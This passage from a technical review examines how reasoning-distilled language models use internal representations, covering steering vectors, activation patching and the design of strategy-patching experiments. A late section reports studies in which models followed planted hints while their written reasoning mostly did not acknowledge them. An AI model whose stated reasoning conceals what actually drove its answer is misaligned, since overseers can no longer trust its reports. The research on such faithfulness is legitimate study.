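These vectors came partly from the backtracking passages, which contain words such as "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* instead recorded hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. In the 8-billion-parameter student, vectors from these earlier positions worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself. At layer 10, the earlier-position vector had a much larger effect than five control edits: random noise, the average hidden state, an amplified copy of the current state, and vectors for deduction and for setting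 up the problem.

Noise still made the student write "wait" more often, and its text remained coherent. Some of the extra backtracking in the first study may therefore have come from disturbing the model.

### The same direction before and after distillation

The 8-billion-parameter student descends from Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers could test the same edits on the model from before distillation. They ran the base model over the student's solutions and computed a second backtracking vector from the base model's hidden states. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding each vector to each model gave these results:

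| Source of the vector | Effect in the base model | Effect in the distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Distilled student | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The vector from the base model steered the student about as well as the student's own vector. It did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" when multiplied by the output matrix. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering.

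The base model's hidden states therefore already varied along this direction, but later layers responded to it with backtracking only after distillation, which seems to have given the direction a new use. The evidence comes from one student model, and the measure counts only the words "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss backtracking that the base model expressed in other words.

The direction is a poor probe for backtracking because hidden states point along it in much of the student's ordinary text, and backtracking also occurs where they do not. The researchers suggest that it is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking, which would explain why moderate edits worked and small ones did not. Steering has shown that later layers respond to the direction, but not how much of the student's normal backtracking depends on it.

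Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared the Qwen-based students with their base models by means of a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature $k$ has a single activation $f_k$ but a separate direction in each model, $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{student}}$. The relative size of the two directions,

$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{student}}\|}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_k^{\text{student}}\|},$$

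is 0.5 for a feature of equal size in both models and 1 for a feature found only in the student. Most of the 32,768 features were near 0.5. The features most specific to the students included self-reflection and the checking of calculations.

Baek and Tegmark then removed features that were often active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The scores of these words fell sharply in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models, which they interpret as evidence that the features cause reasoning in the distilled models. But they removed only features with $r_k>0.5$. Removing a feature subtracts $f_k d_k$ from the hidden state, so these edits were larger in the distilled model than in the base model, and nine times as large when $r_k=0.9$. The distilled model would probably show a larger effect even if both models used the feature in the same way. Edits of equal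 size would make a fairer comparison.

They also added single features to a student during generation. A self-reflection feature lengthened its response to "What is the next number in the sequence: 1, 2, 3?" from 289 words to 970. The unsteered student had answered 6, while the steered one invented multiple-choice options and eventually chose the option for 4. A deduction feature shortened the solution to a system of equations from 842 words to 461 without changing the answer. These are individual examples, so they show that such changes can happen but not how often. Baek and Tegmark could not make the base model correct itself more by steering it, which agrees with the result for Llama.

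### How much of the gap a base model can close

A base model that already represents reasoning behaviours might reason well if something else decided when each behaviour should occur. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a hybrid of two models. A base model writes the text, and a thinking model, which has been trained to write long reasoning before it answers, processes the text as it is written and determines how to steer the base model.

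The researchers first used a small sparse autoencoder to group the thinking model's sentences by type of reasoning step. For each type, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's next sentence. They also trained a general "bias" vector on randomly chosen solutions to capture features such as writing in the first person. During generation, the autoencoder identifies the type of the current step from the thinking model's hidden states, and the hybrid model adds the matching vector to the base model. It tries several strengths and keeps the token to which the thinking model assigns the highest probability.

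On MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the accuracies in percent were:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek student, 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek student, 14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek student, 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
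| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

The headline result, 91% of the gap recovered while steering 12% of the tokens, is for QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning rather than distilled from DeepSeek. For the distilled models, the hybrid recovered between 3.5% and 60.4% of the gap. The 3.5% came from the Llama pair in which backtracking is so easy to steer, so a direction that controls a behaviour may do little for accuracy. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in the other.

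Venhoff and colleagues ran three controls on the QwQ pair. The bias vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%. Adding random vectors to it gave 77.2%, and adding the trained vectors for randomly chosen categories gave 77.8%. The full hybrid reached 84.4%. About 13 of the 21 points gained therefore came from the bias vector, which captures general style, and about seven depended on adding the right vector at the right time.

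The seven points are the better evidence for causal use, because neither random vectors nor badly timed ones could produce them. But they don't fully support the claim that thinking models mainly learn when to use existing skills, because the thinking model contributes more than timing: it also chooses among the candidate tokens. If the controls kept that step, their low scores suggest that choosing among badly steered candidates adds little, but choosing among well-steered ones could still help.

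In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained constant vectors for accuracy, one per layer in four base models, and left all the original weights unchanged. On two mathematics benchmarks, these vectors matched and sometimes exceeded the accuracy of full fine-tuning. This supports the view that base models already have much of the necessary ability. It does not identify the strategies involved, since training for accuracy can favour any change that improves it.

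### From clusters to injected vectors

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) make the clearest attempt to base interventions on clusters. They recorded hidden states while Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version fine-tuned for reasoning, worked on four kinds of task, including the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). They divided the states at layer 17 into 50 clusters and named each cluster after the text around its tokens. One cluster corresponded to choosing the nearest unvisited city, and others to computing a distance or checking a result.

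Lippl and colleagues then made a vector for each cluster and injected it into Phi-4. The vector was not the cluster's mean. It was the average output, on the cluster's tokens, of 35 attention heads that matter for learning from examples in a prompt. The table shows the largest increase over the unsteered model, in percent:

| Injected vector | Share of nearest-neighbour paths | Number of different paths | Verification words |
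|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 56.1 | 72.0 | 104.3 |
| Generate a path | 4.8 | 143.9 | 25.0 |
| Compute a distance | 22.2 | 36.5 | 198.9 |
| Give the final answer | 23.2 | 34.8 | 82.6 |
| Compare and verify, first cluster | 37.9 | 43.6 | 655.4 |
| Compare and verify, second cluster | 29.5 | 48.4 | 706.5 |

In each column, the largest effect belongs to a vector whose name predicts it. The individual numbers are less reliable because each is the maximum over six layers and several strengths. If 24 such combinations had no real effect and their measured effects varied independently by about 10%, the largest would still average nearly 20%. This may be why all 18 entries are positive, even where the vector's name predicts no increase.

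A stricter test used vectors from another task. The researchers extracted one vector for naming the first node of a path in a small graph and another for naming the last node. They injected each into Phi-4 just after it wrote a path in a travelling salesperson problem. The first-node vector made the model mention the first city more often, and the last-node vector did the same for the last city ($p<10^{-6}$ for each). Neither had a detectable effect on the other city. Disturbance or a general change in style would not easily explain such selective effects.

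They also injected vectors from AIME, a mathematics competition, into runs on travelling salesperson problems. Vectors for spatial reasoning and for planning a final answer made Phi-4 generate more paths and a higher share of nearest-neighbour paths. The effects were statistically significant but less specific, since planning a final answer has no obvious connection with visiting the nearest city.

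*AlgoTrace* is one of the few studies that come close to steering a strategy, because always visiting the nearest city is a greedy strategy. However, these tests steered Phi-4, not its reasoning version. Phi-4's solutions to the traveling salesman problem fell into two groups, a search through all the routes and a guess without refinement. Moving the model from one group to the other would test a whole strategy more directly than raising the share of one kind of path.

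### A decodable direction that did not steer

*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, 2026) reports a null result in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama student in which backtracking vectors work. Liu and Sreedhar studied reasoning errors such as neglecting base rates, using 470 problems with a tempting wrong answer. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from before the model began to write, then added the probe's direction throughout generation, at strengths from −5 to 5.

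In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same design, the share of lures chosen ranged from 31% to 69% and changed steadily with the strength of the edit. Edits at four layers of the distilled student produced only small, irregular changes, with a range of 5 percentage points at layer 31. The probe could still decode the distinction in the student.

Layer 31 is the last or second-to-last layer of a 32-layer model, too late for an edit to have much effect. The tests at the other layers, including the layer where the probe worked best, are stronger evidence of failure.

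The student may not use the direction, but there are other explanations. It writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, so it has many chances to recover from an edit. The directions that separate the two kinds of response also changed during the reasoning, so a direction from before the first token may not have been relevant later. The size of the edit could matter too, since this study used a fixed unit scale in both models, while the backtracking vectors were as long as an average hidden state.

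*CogBias* (2026) gives another reason to vary the layer and strength of edits. Its steering reduced cognitive biases by 26% to 32%. Biases in judgement and information processing required strong edits in early layers, while social and response biases required only gentle edits in middle layers. Liu and Sreedhar therefore claim only that a fixed edit that controls one model can fail in its distilled relative even though the information remains decodable. They do not rule out edits calibrated to the student, spread over several layers or adjusted during generation.

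### Teacher states that a student can use

A teacher's hidden state may contain a useful strategy in a form that the student's layers cannot use. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *OPMD* (on-policy mechanism distillation). In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. OPMD also trains the student's hidden states.

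Their first experiments patched hidden states from one model into another. Patching in states from a model trained by reinforcement learning improved its base model's accuracy on AMC, a mathematics competition. A larger teacher has hidden states of a different size, so the researchers trained a projector to map them into the student's space. When they trained the projector to minimise the squared distance from the student's states, the patches could severely disrupt the student's text. When they trained it to improve the student's output, patches at a range of depths raised accuracy substantially.

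A projector can closely match the student's state and still disrupt later layers. Suppose the state is $(100, 1)$ and later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate. Training on distance would favour a projector that produces $(100,-1)$, with a squared error of 4, over one that produces $(90,1)$, with a squared error of 100, even though the first reverses the sign and the second preserves it.

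OPMD uses this idea in two stages. In the first, it adds the projected teacher state to the student's state,

$$\tilde h^S = h^S + P(h^T),$$

and trains only the projector $P$, so that the frozen student's predictions match the teacher's. In the second, the student learns to produce the states $\tilde h^S$ by itself, on text that it has written. The teacher and the projector are then no longer needed.

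Across three teacher-student pairs, OPMD was 2.66 to 7.04 percentage points more accurate on AMC than on-policy distillation from outputs alone. On two years of the harder AIME competition, the difference ranged from −0.20 to 4.37 points. These tests are small, with 40 AMC problems and 30 AIME problems per year, although the models attempted each problem 16 times.

Shi and colleagues also tried the method in ordinary training on a teacher's written solutions, with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. Adding the hidden-state targets raised AMC accuracy from 22.50% to 25.31% and AIME 2025 accuracy from 1.46% to 1.81%. It lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 4.33% to 3.88%, so the benefit in this setting is uncertain.

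Matching the teacher's states directly was less stable. One version combined a squared-distance loss with output distillation, and training collapsed at all three weights tested. At the smallest weight, the student solved 3.44% of AMC problems and every response ran to the length limit. Another version used projectors fitted in advance. Its accuracy was 38.02% after 512 updates, close to OPMD's 39.06%, but fell to 7.19% after 1,024 updates, when OPMD reached 40.68%. The two versions also differed in other training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the projectors first.

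These results are good evidence that closeness to the student's states is a poor measure of usefulness. They are weaker evidence that the student receives the teacher's way of solving problems, because the projector learns to reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities and could do this partly by writing the teacher's next token into the student's hidden state.

### The preferred route without the success rate

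To find out where the improvement lies, Shi and colleagues copied the weights of some layers from the fully trained student into the raw student, the model from before OPMD. The patched model then computed its own hidden states. These are the results on AMC:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw student | 14.84 | 3,147 |
| Raw student with trained layers 1–7 | 31.88 | 1,785 |
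| Raw student with trained layers 8–14 | 34.06 | 1,936 |
| Raw student with trained layers 15–28 | 23.59 | 2,494 |
| Fully trained student | 40.68 | 2,462 |

Layers 8 to 14 by themselves recovered 74% of the improvement, layers 1 to 7 recovered 66%, and layers 15 to 28 recovered 34%. These figures add up to 174%, so the three groups' contributions must overlap, and the 74% cannot be attributed to layers 8 to 14 alone.

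The researchers next examined how three of these models solved two problems. The first asks how many digits $8^5\cdot5^{10}\cdot15^5$ has. A direct solution rewrites the number as $243\cdot10^{15}$ and counts 18 digits, while a mediated solution uses a logarithm. The second problem has three full glasses and a fourth that is one-third full, and asks how much to pour from each full glass to make all the levels equal. A direct solution sets up an equation for the amount poured. A mediated solution first calculates the final level, five-sixths of a glass, and then subtracts. Each model gave 16 responses to each problem:

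| Problem | Result | Layers 1–7 | Layers 8–14 | Full student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| | Mediated | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| | Correct | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Glasses | Direct | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| | Mediated | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| | Correct | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The model with the trained layers 8 to 14 chose the mediated route almost as often as the full student but was correct less often. Individual responses show that it can choose a strategy and still make a mistake carrying it out. In one, it chose the logarithm but kept an extra factor of $2^{15}$ and got 22 digits. In another, it correctly calculated that each full glass must lose one-sixth, but then gave one-half, the total from all three glasses, as the amount to pour from each.

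The researchers warn against generalising from these cases. They chose the two problems before comparing the routes, but they chose them because the full student clearly outperformed the model with trained layers 1 to 7. Another language model, GPT 5.6 luna, labelled the routes without being told which model had written each response. Its labels matched the original analysis on all 48 responses to the first problem and on 42 of 48 to the second. These figures measure agreement between two sets of model annotations, not accuracy against human labels. The researchers do not claim that the differences between the routes are statistically significant or that the layers have specialised functions.

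The counts support their caution, since Fisher's exact test comparing the number of mediated solutions with layers 1–7 and with layers 8–14 gives p-values of about 0.15 for the digits and 0.16 for the glasses. The comparison also omits the raw student's routes. If the raw student already preferred mediated solutions, the trained layers 8–14 did not restore that preference, and the trained layers 1–7 weakened it. Copying the same layers from a student trained only on the teacher's outputs would show whether any change in route is specific to OPMD.

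### Training on the mechanism directly

Training can also target components whose function researchers already understand. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) used Llama models with 8 billion parameters as teachers and Llama models with 1 and 3 billion as students. The tasks were tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character believes. For the first task, earlier work had identified the attention heads that find the relevant box and fetch its contents. The researchers paired the teacher's heads with student heads and rewarded the student when inputs that produced similar outputs in a teacher head also did so in the paired student head.

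On box tracking, the 3-billion-parameter student began at 72% accuracy. Training the chosen heads on answers alone raised it to 77%, and aligning the paired heads as well raised it to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. Aligning whole layers instead gave 79%. Aligning random pairs of heads lowered accuracy to 63%, so the choice of pairs mattered. On the belief task, aligning the heads raised accuracy less, from 62% to 65%.

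The pairing rule is nevertheless crude. It compares the accuracy lost when each head is removed, but measures both losses from the student's baseline $P_S$. If $P_S^{-h}$ is the student's accuracy without head $h$ and $P_T^{-g}$ the teacher's without head $g$, the distance between the heads is

$$\left|(P_S-P_S^{-h})-(P_S-P_T^{-g})\right| = \left|P_T^{-g}-P_S^{-h}\right|.$$

The rule pairs a student head with a teacher head when removing them leaves the two models equally accurate. A student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 2 points, from 72% to 70%, would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 15 points, from 85% to 70%.

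Higher accuracy doesn't show that the student adopted the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues tested this separately in the 1-billion-parameter student, using new prompts for the internal measures:

| Measure on box tracking | Before training | Answers only | Answers and paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
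| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The training loss directly optimizes for similarity, so the increase in similarity is unsurprising. The last row is stronger evidence. It uses patching of individual heads to compare each student head's effect on the answer with that of its teacher counterpart. Training on answers alone improved accuracy by five points but brought the student's heads only slightly closer to the teacher's, so a student can become more accurate without acquiring much of the teacher's mechanism.

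Training did not improve one measure, the number of the student's 20 most influential heads that belonged to its identified circuit. That number fell from 20 to 16 after training on answers alone, and from 20 to 18 after training on paired heads. Both tasks have short answers, and the method requires a known circuit. No one has identified a comparable circuit for choosing between dynamic programming and greedy algorithms.

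### From behaviours to whole strategies

Backtracking can occur within any strategy, and steering it can change a final answer without changing the strategy the student represents. Suppose the coin student has used greedy for the amount 14 with coins 1, 7 and 10 and is about to answer 5. A backtracking vector makes it write "wait" and recheck its work, and it finds that two coins of 7 are enough. Switching to dynamic programming would also change the answer from 5 to 2, but the vector contains nothing about tables or smaller amounts.

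*AlgoTrace* and *OPMD* come closer to intervening on strategies, but *AlgoTrace* steered a model other than the reasoning-trained one, and *OPMD* changed weights instead of transplanting a strategy's hidden states. The answers to the two problems in *OPMD* also don't reveal which route the model took, because both routes lead to the same correct answer. *MIND* found clusters for whole ways of reasoning but did not intervene on them. Sahoo and colleagues also found such clusters, but steered between them on at most 15 problems.

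None of these studies takes hidden states from a distilled student's solution by one strategy, patches them into its solution by another, and checks both the steps and the answer. The backtracking results suggest where such an experiment could begin. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, layers 10 to 12 respond to edits, and states recorded shortly before a behaviour are better for steering that behaviour than states recorded during it. For a strategy, the corresponding position is the end of the problem statement.

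## Which changes in a student's answers would show causal use

If an experimenter patches a student's hidden state at the end of a coin problem and the answer changes, the student may have switched strategy, or the edit may have made it miscalculate. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to work out beforehand how each would change the answer.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose the strategy clusters are linearly separable at the last token of the problem. The representation might select the strategy. It might instead control only the wording, such as whether the student writes "take the largest coin", while another part of the computation determines the arithmetic. It might also be an unused by-product of reading the prompt. Finally, the edit might damage the student's computation in general, in which case its effect is not evidence about the representation.

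The table gives the predictions for the student that uses dynamic programming for stamps and greedy for coins. It covers stamp problems on which the two strategies give different answers. The patch inserts a state from a greedy run.

| Edit | Explanation | Strategy followed | Final answer | Type of error | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Selects strategy | Same mix for stamps and coins | Minimum or greedy answer, matching the steps | Greedy, correctly carried out | Unchanged |
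| | Controls wording | Dynamic programming, in mixed wording | Minimum | As before | Unchanged |
| | Unused | Dynamic programming | Minimum | As before | Unchanged |
| | Damage | Often unclear | Scattered | Slips, broken steps | Worse |
| Patch towards greedy | Selects strategy | Greedy | Greedy answer | Greedy, correctly carried out | Unchanged |
| | Controls wording | Dynamic programming, in greedy wording | Minimum | As before | Unchanged |
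| | Unused | Dynamic programming | Minimum | As before | Unchanged |
| | Damage | Often unclear | Scattered | Slips, broken steps | Worse |
| Random edit | Selects strategy, controls wording or unused | Dynamic programming | Minimum | As before | Unchanged |
| | Damage | As unclear as after the real edit | As scattered | Slips, broken steps | As much worse |

The patch distinguishes between the explanations better than erasure does. After erasure, a student can recover the strategy from the text it has already written, so a representation that selects the strategy may look unused.

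More than one explanation can apply to the same patch, which might switch the strategy on most problems and damage the calculation on a few. The experimenter therefore has to compare how often each happens. Strategy and answer need separate scores because a student can choose a strategy and then carry it out badly, as some of the partly trained *OPMD* models did. If the representation controls how the student carries out a strategy rather than which one it chooses, the student might start a table and then fill it in by taking the largest coin.

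The unrelated tasks should include plain addition and subtraction as well as, for example, geography questions, because an edit that damaged only arithmetic would scatter the answers to coin problems while leaving the geography answers intact.

### Answers that only one strategy gives

With coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, a patch from dynamic programming to greedy should change the answer from 2 coins to 3, and the reverse patch should change it from 3 to 2. With coins 1, 5 and 10 and the amount 17, either patch should change the steps but leave the answer at 4 coins. If the answer to the second problem changes too, the patch has damaged some of the student's computation.

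The answer 3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a damaged student that miscounts by one would also give it. Many textbook cases have this weakness. For example, *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond* (2023) uses coins 1, 5, 15 and 20 with the amount 30, where greedy takes three coins and the minimum is two.

A simple family of problems avoids the difficulty. Take coins $1$, $m$ and $m+1$ and the amount $2m$, with $m \ge 3$. Two coins of value $m$ are enough. Greedy takes $m+1$ first, which leaves $m-1$, and then needs $m-1$ coins of value 1:

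$$\text{minimum} = 2, \qquad \text{greedy} = 1 + (m-1) = m.$$

Coins 1, 3 and 4 are the case $m=3$. With $m=9$, the coins are 1, 9 and 10, the amount is 18, and the greedy answer is 9 coins, which a random error would rarely produce. The greedy answer also changes with $m$, so a patch that only carried over the donor's number would not produce the greedy answer for a recipient with a different $m$.

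The experimenter can change how a problem looks without changing either answer. Cai lists 1, 7, 10 and 50 as a set of coins on which greedy sometimes fails. It fails for the amount 14, and because the 50 coin is too large to use, the answers are the same as for 1, 7 and 10.

Published patching experiments show why it matters which answer a model switches to. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines models that reason in a short series of hidden vectors instead of written steps. The researchers replaced the state in one problem with the state from another that had a different intermediate result. At the first position, the patch changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 90.1%. Two positions later, these figures were 91.0% and 71.5%. The share of patches that produced a third answer therefore rose from 8.6% to 19.5%, an increase that can't be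 seen from the rate of changed answers alone.

### Counts for a hypothetical experiment

The next table gives invented numbers for an experiment with 200 diagnostic problems, on which the greedy answer exceeds the minimum by at least three, and 200 problems on which both strategies give the same answer. The last three rows are alternative results of the same patch.

| Condition | Greedy wording | Greedy steps | Minimum | Greedy answer | Other answer | Correct on non-diagnostic problems |
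|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 | 5 | 188 | 4 | 8 | 190 |
| Random edits, average of 20 | 14 | 9 | 178 | 8 | 14 | 187 |
| Patch: selects strategy | 132 | 128 | 62 | 124 | 14 | 186 |
| Patch: controls wording | 132 | 9 | 180 | 7 | 13 | 187 |
| Patch: damage | 40 | 24 | 92 | 20 | 88 | 96 |

If the representation selects the strategy, the patched student gives the greedy answer on 62% of diagnostic problems, against 4% after random edits. The effect is

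$$\frac{124}{200} - \frac{8}{200} = 58 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Other wrong answers are no more common than after random edits, and accuracy on the non-diagnostic problems is almost the same. In the row for wording, the text changes on as many problems, but the answers stay the same. In the row for damage, fewer than half of the answers are still the minimum, but only 20 of the 108 changed or wrong answers are the greedy answer.

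If none of the 20 random directions produced as many as 124 greedy answers, the p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, the lowest possible with 20 directions. Adding more problems would not lower this minimum, because it depends only on the number of directions. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least 100 random directions. If the experiment covers 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold equally among them, each layer needs at least 239 directions.

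The number of greedy answers after each random edit is also worth reporting. If these numbers averaged 8 with a standard deviation of 3, the patch's count would be almost 39 standard deviations above that average, but the p-value would still be 0.048.

### Labelling the strategies blind

The experimenter has to decide which strategy each written solution followed. If they know which solutions came from patched runs, they may label an ambiguous one with the strategy they expected. They should therefore see the solutions in random order, with no sign of which runs were patched, and have "neither strategy" as a possible label.

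A program can do much of this for coin problems by checking whether each step subtracts the largest coin that fits, or whether each table entry is one more than the smallest of the entries it depends on. It should examine the numbers and ignore statements such as "we use dynamic programming."

Free-form solutions usually need a language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used one to decide whether written reasoning acknowledged a hint, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. A strategy judge that was wrong equally often about both strategies would report

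$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

when the true share of greedy solutions was $p$. An increase from 10% to 70% would appear as an increase from 26% to 62%, so 60 points would shrink to 36.

Errors that depend on wording are worse because they can create a false effect. If the patch changes only the wording and the judge labels by wording, the representation will appear to select the strategy. The experimenter can test for this by rewriting correct greedy solutions in the style of dynamic programming, and vice versa, then checking whether the judge still identifies the strategy correctly.

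### Dose and reversal

If a direction selects the strategy, a larger edit along it should make greedy more likely, and the opposite edit should make it less likely. Damage usually grows with the size of an edit in either direction. Let $F(\alpha)$ be the share of greedy solutions after an edit of strength $\alpha$. The part of the effect that depends on the sign and the part that does not are

$$\frac{F(\alpha)-F(-\alpha)}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{F(\alpha)+F(-\alpha)}{2}-F(0).$$

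Suppose 40% of solutions are greedy without an edit, 70% at $\alpha=1$ and 10% at $\alpha=-1$. The signed part is then 30 points and the unsigned part is zero. If scattered wrong answers instead rise from 4% without an edit to 20% at both $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=-1$, the signed part is zero and the unsigned part is 16 points. The test needs problems on which the student uses both strategies fairly often, since a share that starts at 95% cannot rise much.

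Using the largest edit that leaves the text coherent is risky. Sahoo and colleagues chose their edit strength in roughly this way, after trying 15 candidates on five held-out problems. When they added two vectors at once, each at that strength, every output collapsed by their measure, whether the vectors were targeted or random. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the combined edit was only about 1.41 times as long as a single one. Their main test therefore used edits not far below a size that broke the model. Testing a range of smaller edits would have been more informative.

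In another check, patching back, the experimenter inserts the greedy component after layer 14 and restores the original component at the same position a few layers later. If the effect depends on that component in the later layers, the student should return to dynamic programming and to the answer 2. If the edit has damaged other parts of the state, restoring this one component will not repair them. Restoring the whole state would be less informative because it would also undo most kinds of damage. The return may be only partial, because later positions can attend to the edited state in the layers between the two edits.

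### Effects that pass through the written steps

A patch at the end of the problem can change the answer by changing what the student writes, or it can act on the answer through hidden states alone. Causal mediation analysis separates these routes. Let $T_0$ be the solution that the student writes without the edit and $T_1$ the one it writes with the edit, both cut off before they state the answer. Let $g(e,T)$ be the probability of the greedy answer when the student reads the text $T$, with the edit present ($e=1$) or absent ($e=0$). Then

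$$\text{total effect} = g(1,T_1)-g(0,T_0),$$

$$\text{effect through the text} = g(0,T_1)-g(0,T_0),$$

$$\text{effect outside the text} = g(1,T_0)-g(0,T_0).$$

To continue the invented experiment, suppose the probabilities are 2% for $g(0,T_0)$, 62% for $g(1,T_1)$, 57% for $g(0,T_1)$ and 4% for $g(1,T_0)$. The total effect is 60 points. The new text alone accounts for 55 of these and the edit alone for 2. The remaining 3 arise only when the edit and the new text occur together.

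This is the pattern to expect if the representation selects a strategy that the student then writes out. If the student instead kept a correct dynamic programming table but answered 3, the patch would more likely have transferred an answer than a strategy.

If the student is asked for only the answer, the effect cannot pass through written steps. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched states into this kind of prompt. For coin problems, the method works only if the student can find the minimum without writing out steps, which may limit it to small amounts.

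Written reasoning can carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to multiple-choice questions. When the model adopted the hinted answer, at least 80% of its written solutions did not acknowledge the hint, yet mediation analysis found that part of the hint's effect passed through these solutions. In a simpler test, the researchers replaced these solutions with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. A student could likewise use a greedy strategy without naming it, which is another reason to label the steps it takes rather than the strategy it announces.

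Other experiments put the text in conflict with the hidden states. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) gave small two-layer models one rationale as text and inserted the hidden states from another. When the states were inserted after the first layer, 73% to 89% of predictions followed them in models trained for consistency between rationale and claim, compared with 31% in a model without this training. When they were inserted after the second and last layer, every prediction followed the text, as expected for such a late insertion. The test used only 64 pairs per model. A few insertions after the first layer produced an answer that matched neither rationale, which suggests that the edited states were unlike any the model normally produces.

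*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures the route through the hidden states at the positions of the written steps. The researchers replaced these states with states from a run without written reasoning and recorded the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer $y$:

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y\mid x,\ \text{patched})\big).$$

As a placebo, they patched the same number of random positions elsewhere. The placebo is essential because the formula turns every negative value into zero. If a patch lowered the log-probability by 0.2 in half the runs and raised it by 0.2 in the other half, the true average change would be zero, but the reported average would be 0.1.

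Changing the text directly gives another comparison. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence favouring an agent's second-choice action into its reasoning. The sentence always switched the preferred action when the agent's preference for its first choice was below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when the preference was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the action in only 9.6% of cases. An experimenter could similarly insert one greedy step into a dynamic programming solution, with a neutral remark as the control.

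*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts the results of such comparisons. If the written steps carry the reasoning, edits to the text should have the largest effects. If hidden states carry it, edits to those states should change the reasoning even when the text is incomplete or misleading. The paper also considers a third possibility, that most gains come from the extra computation that a longer solution allows. This matters for coin problems because a greedy solution is usually much shorter than a table. A patch that only shortened the solution could lower accuracy, but there would be no reason to expect it to produce the greedy answer in particular.

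### Whether distilled students depend on their steps

Effects through the text are possible only if the student's answer depends on what it has written. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested this in three of DeepSeek's students on six mathematics and logic tasks. They replaced the model's thinking or its final written steps with random reasoning. Separately, they added a misleading remark to the problem, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. For each change, they calculated how much of the original accuracy $A_0$ the model lost:

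$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}.$$

Random steps reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication from 0.99 to 0.652, a relative drop of 34.1%. The researchers counted an effect as causal if it was significant at the 1% level.

Fu and colleagues' ideal structure is a causal chain, in which the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the misleading remark. All three students had this structure on three of the six tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, had it on five. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation does not fix the causal weaknesses of ordinary language models.

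The students' answers depended on their written reasoning in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Half of the combinations fell short of the ideal, but in eight of those nine, the answer depended on both the reasoning and the misleading remark. The exception was the Llama student on one logic benchmark.

Their dependence on the remark was also small. In the 32-billion-parameter student, the three significant effects were 2.3%, 2.6% and 6.1%. The average over all six tasks was 2.5%, compared with 5.3% for an instruction-tuned model built from the same base. Both models had the ideal structure on three tasks, so the count of ideal structures doesn't reflect this difference. The count also depends on sample size. All three students had the ideal structure on the logic benchmark FOLIO, but FOLIO has only 204 problems, against 500 or 600 for the others, which makes a small effect of the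 remark harder to detect.

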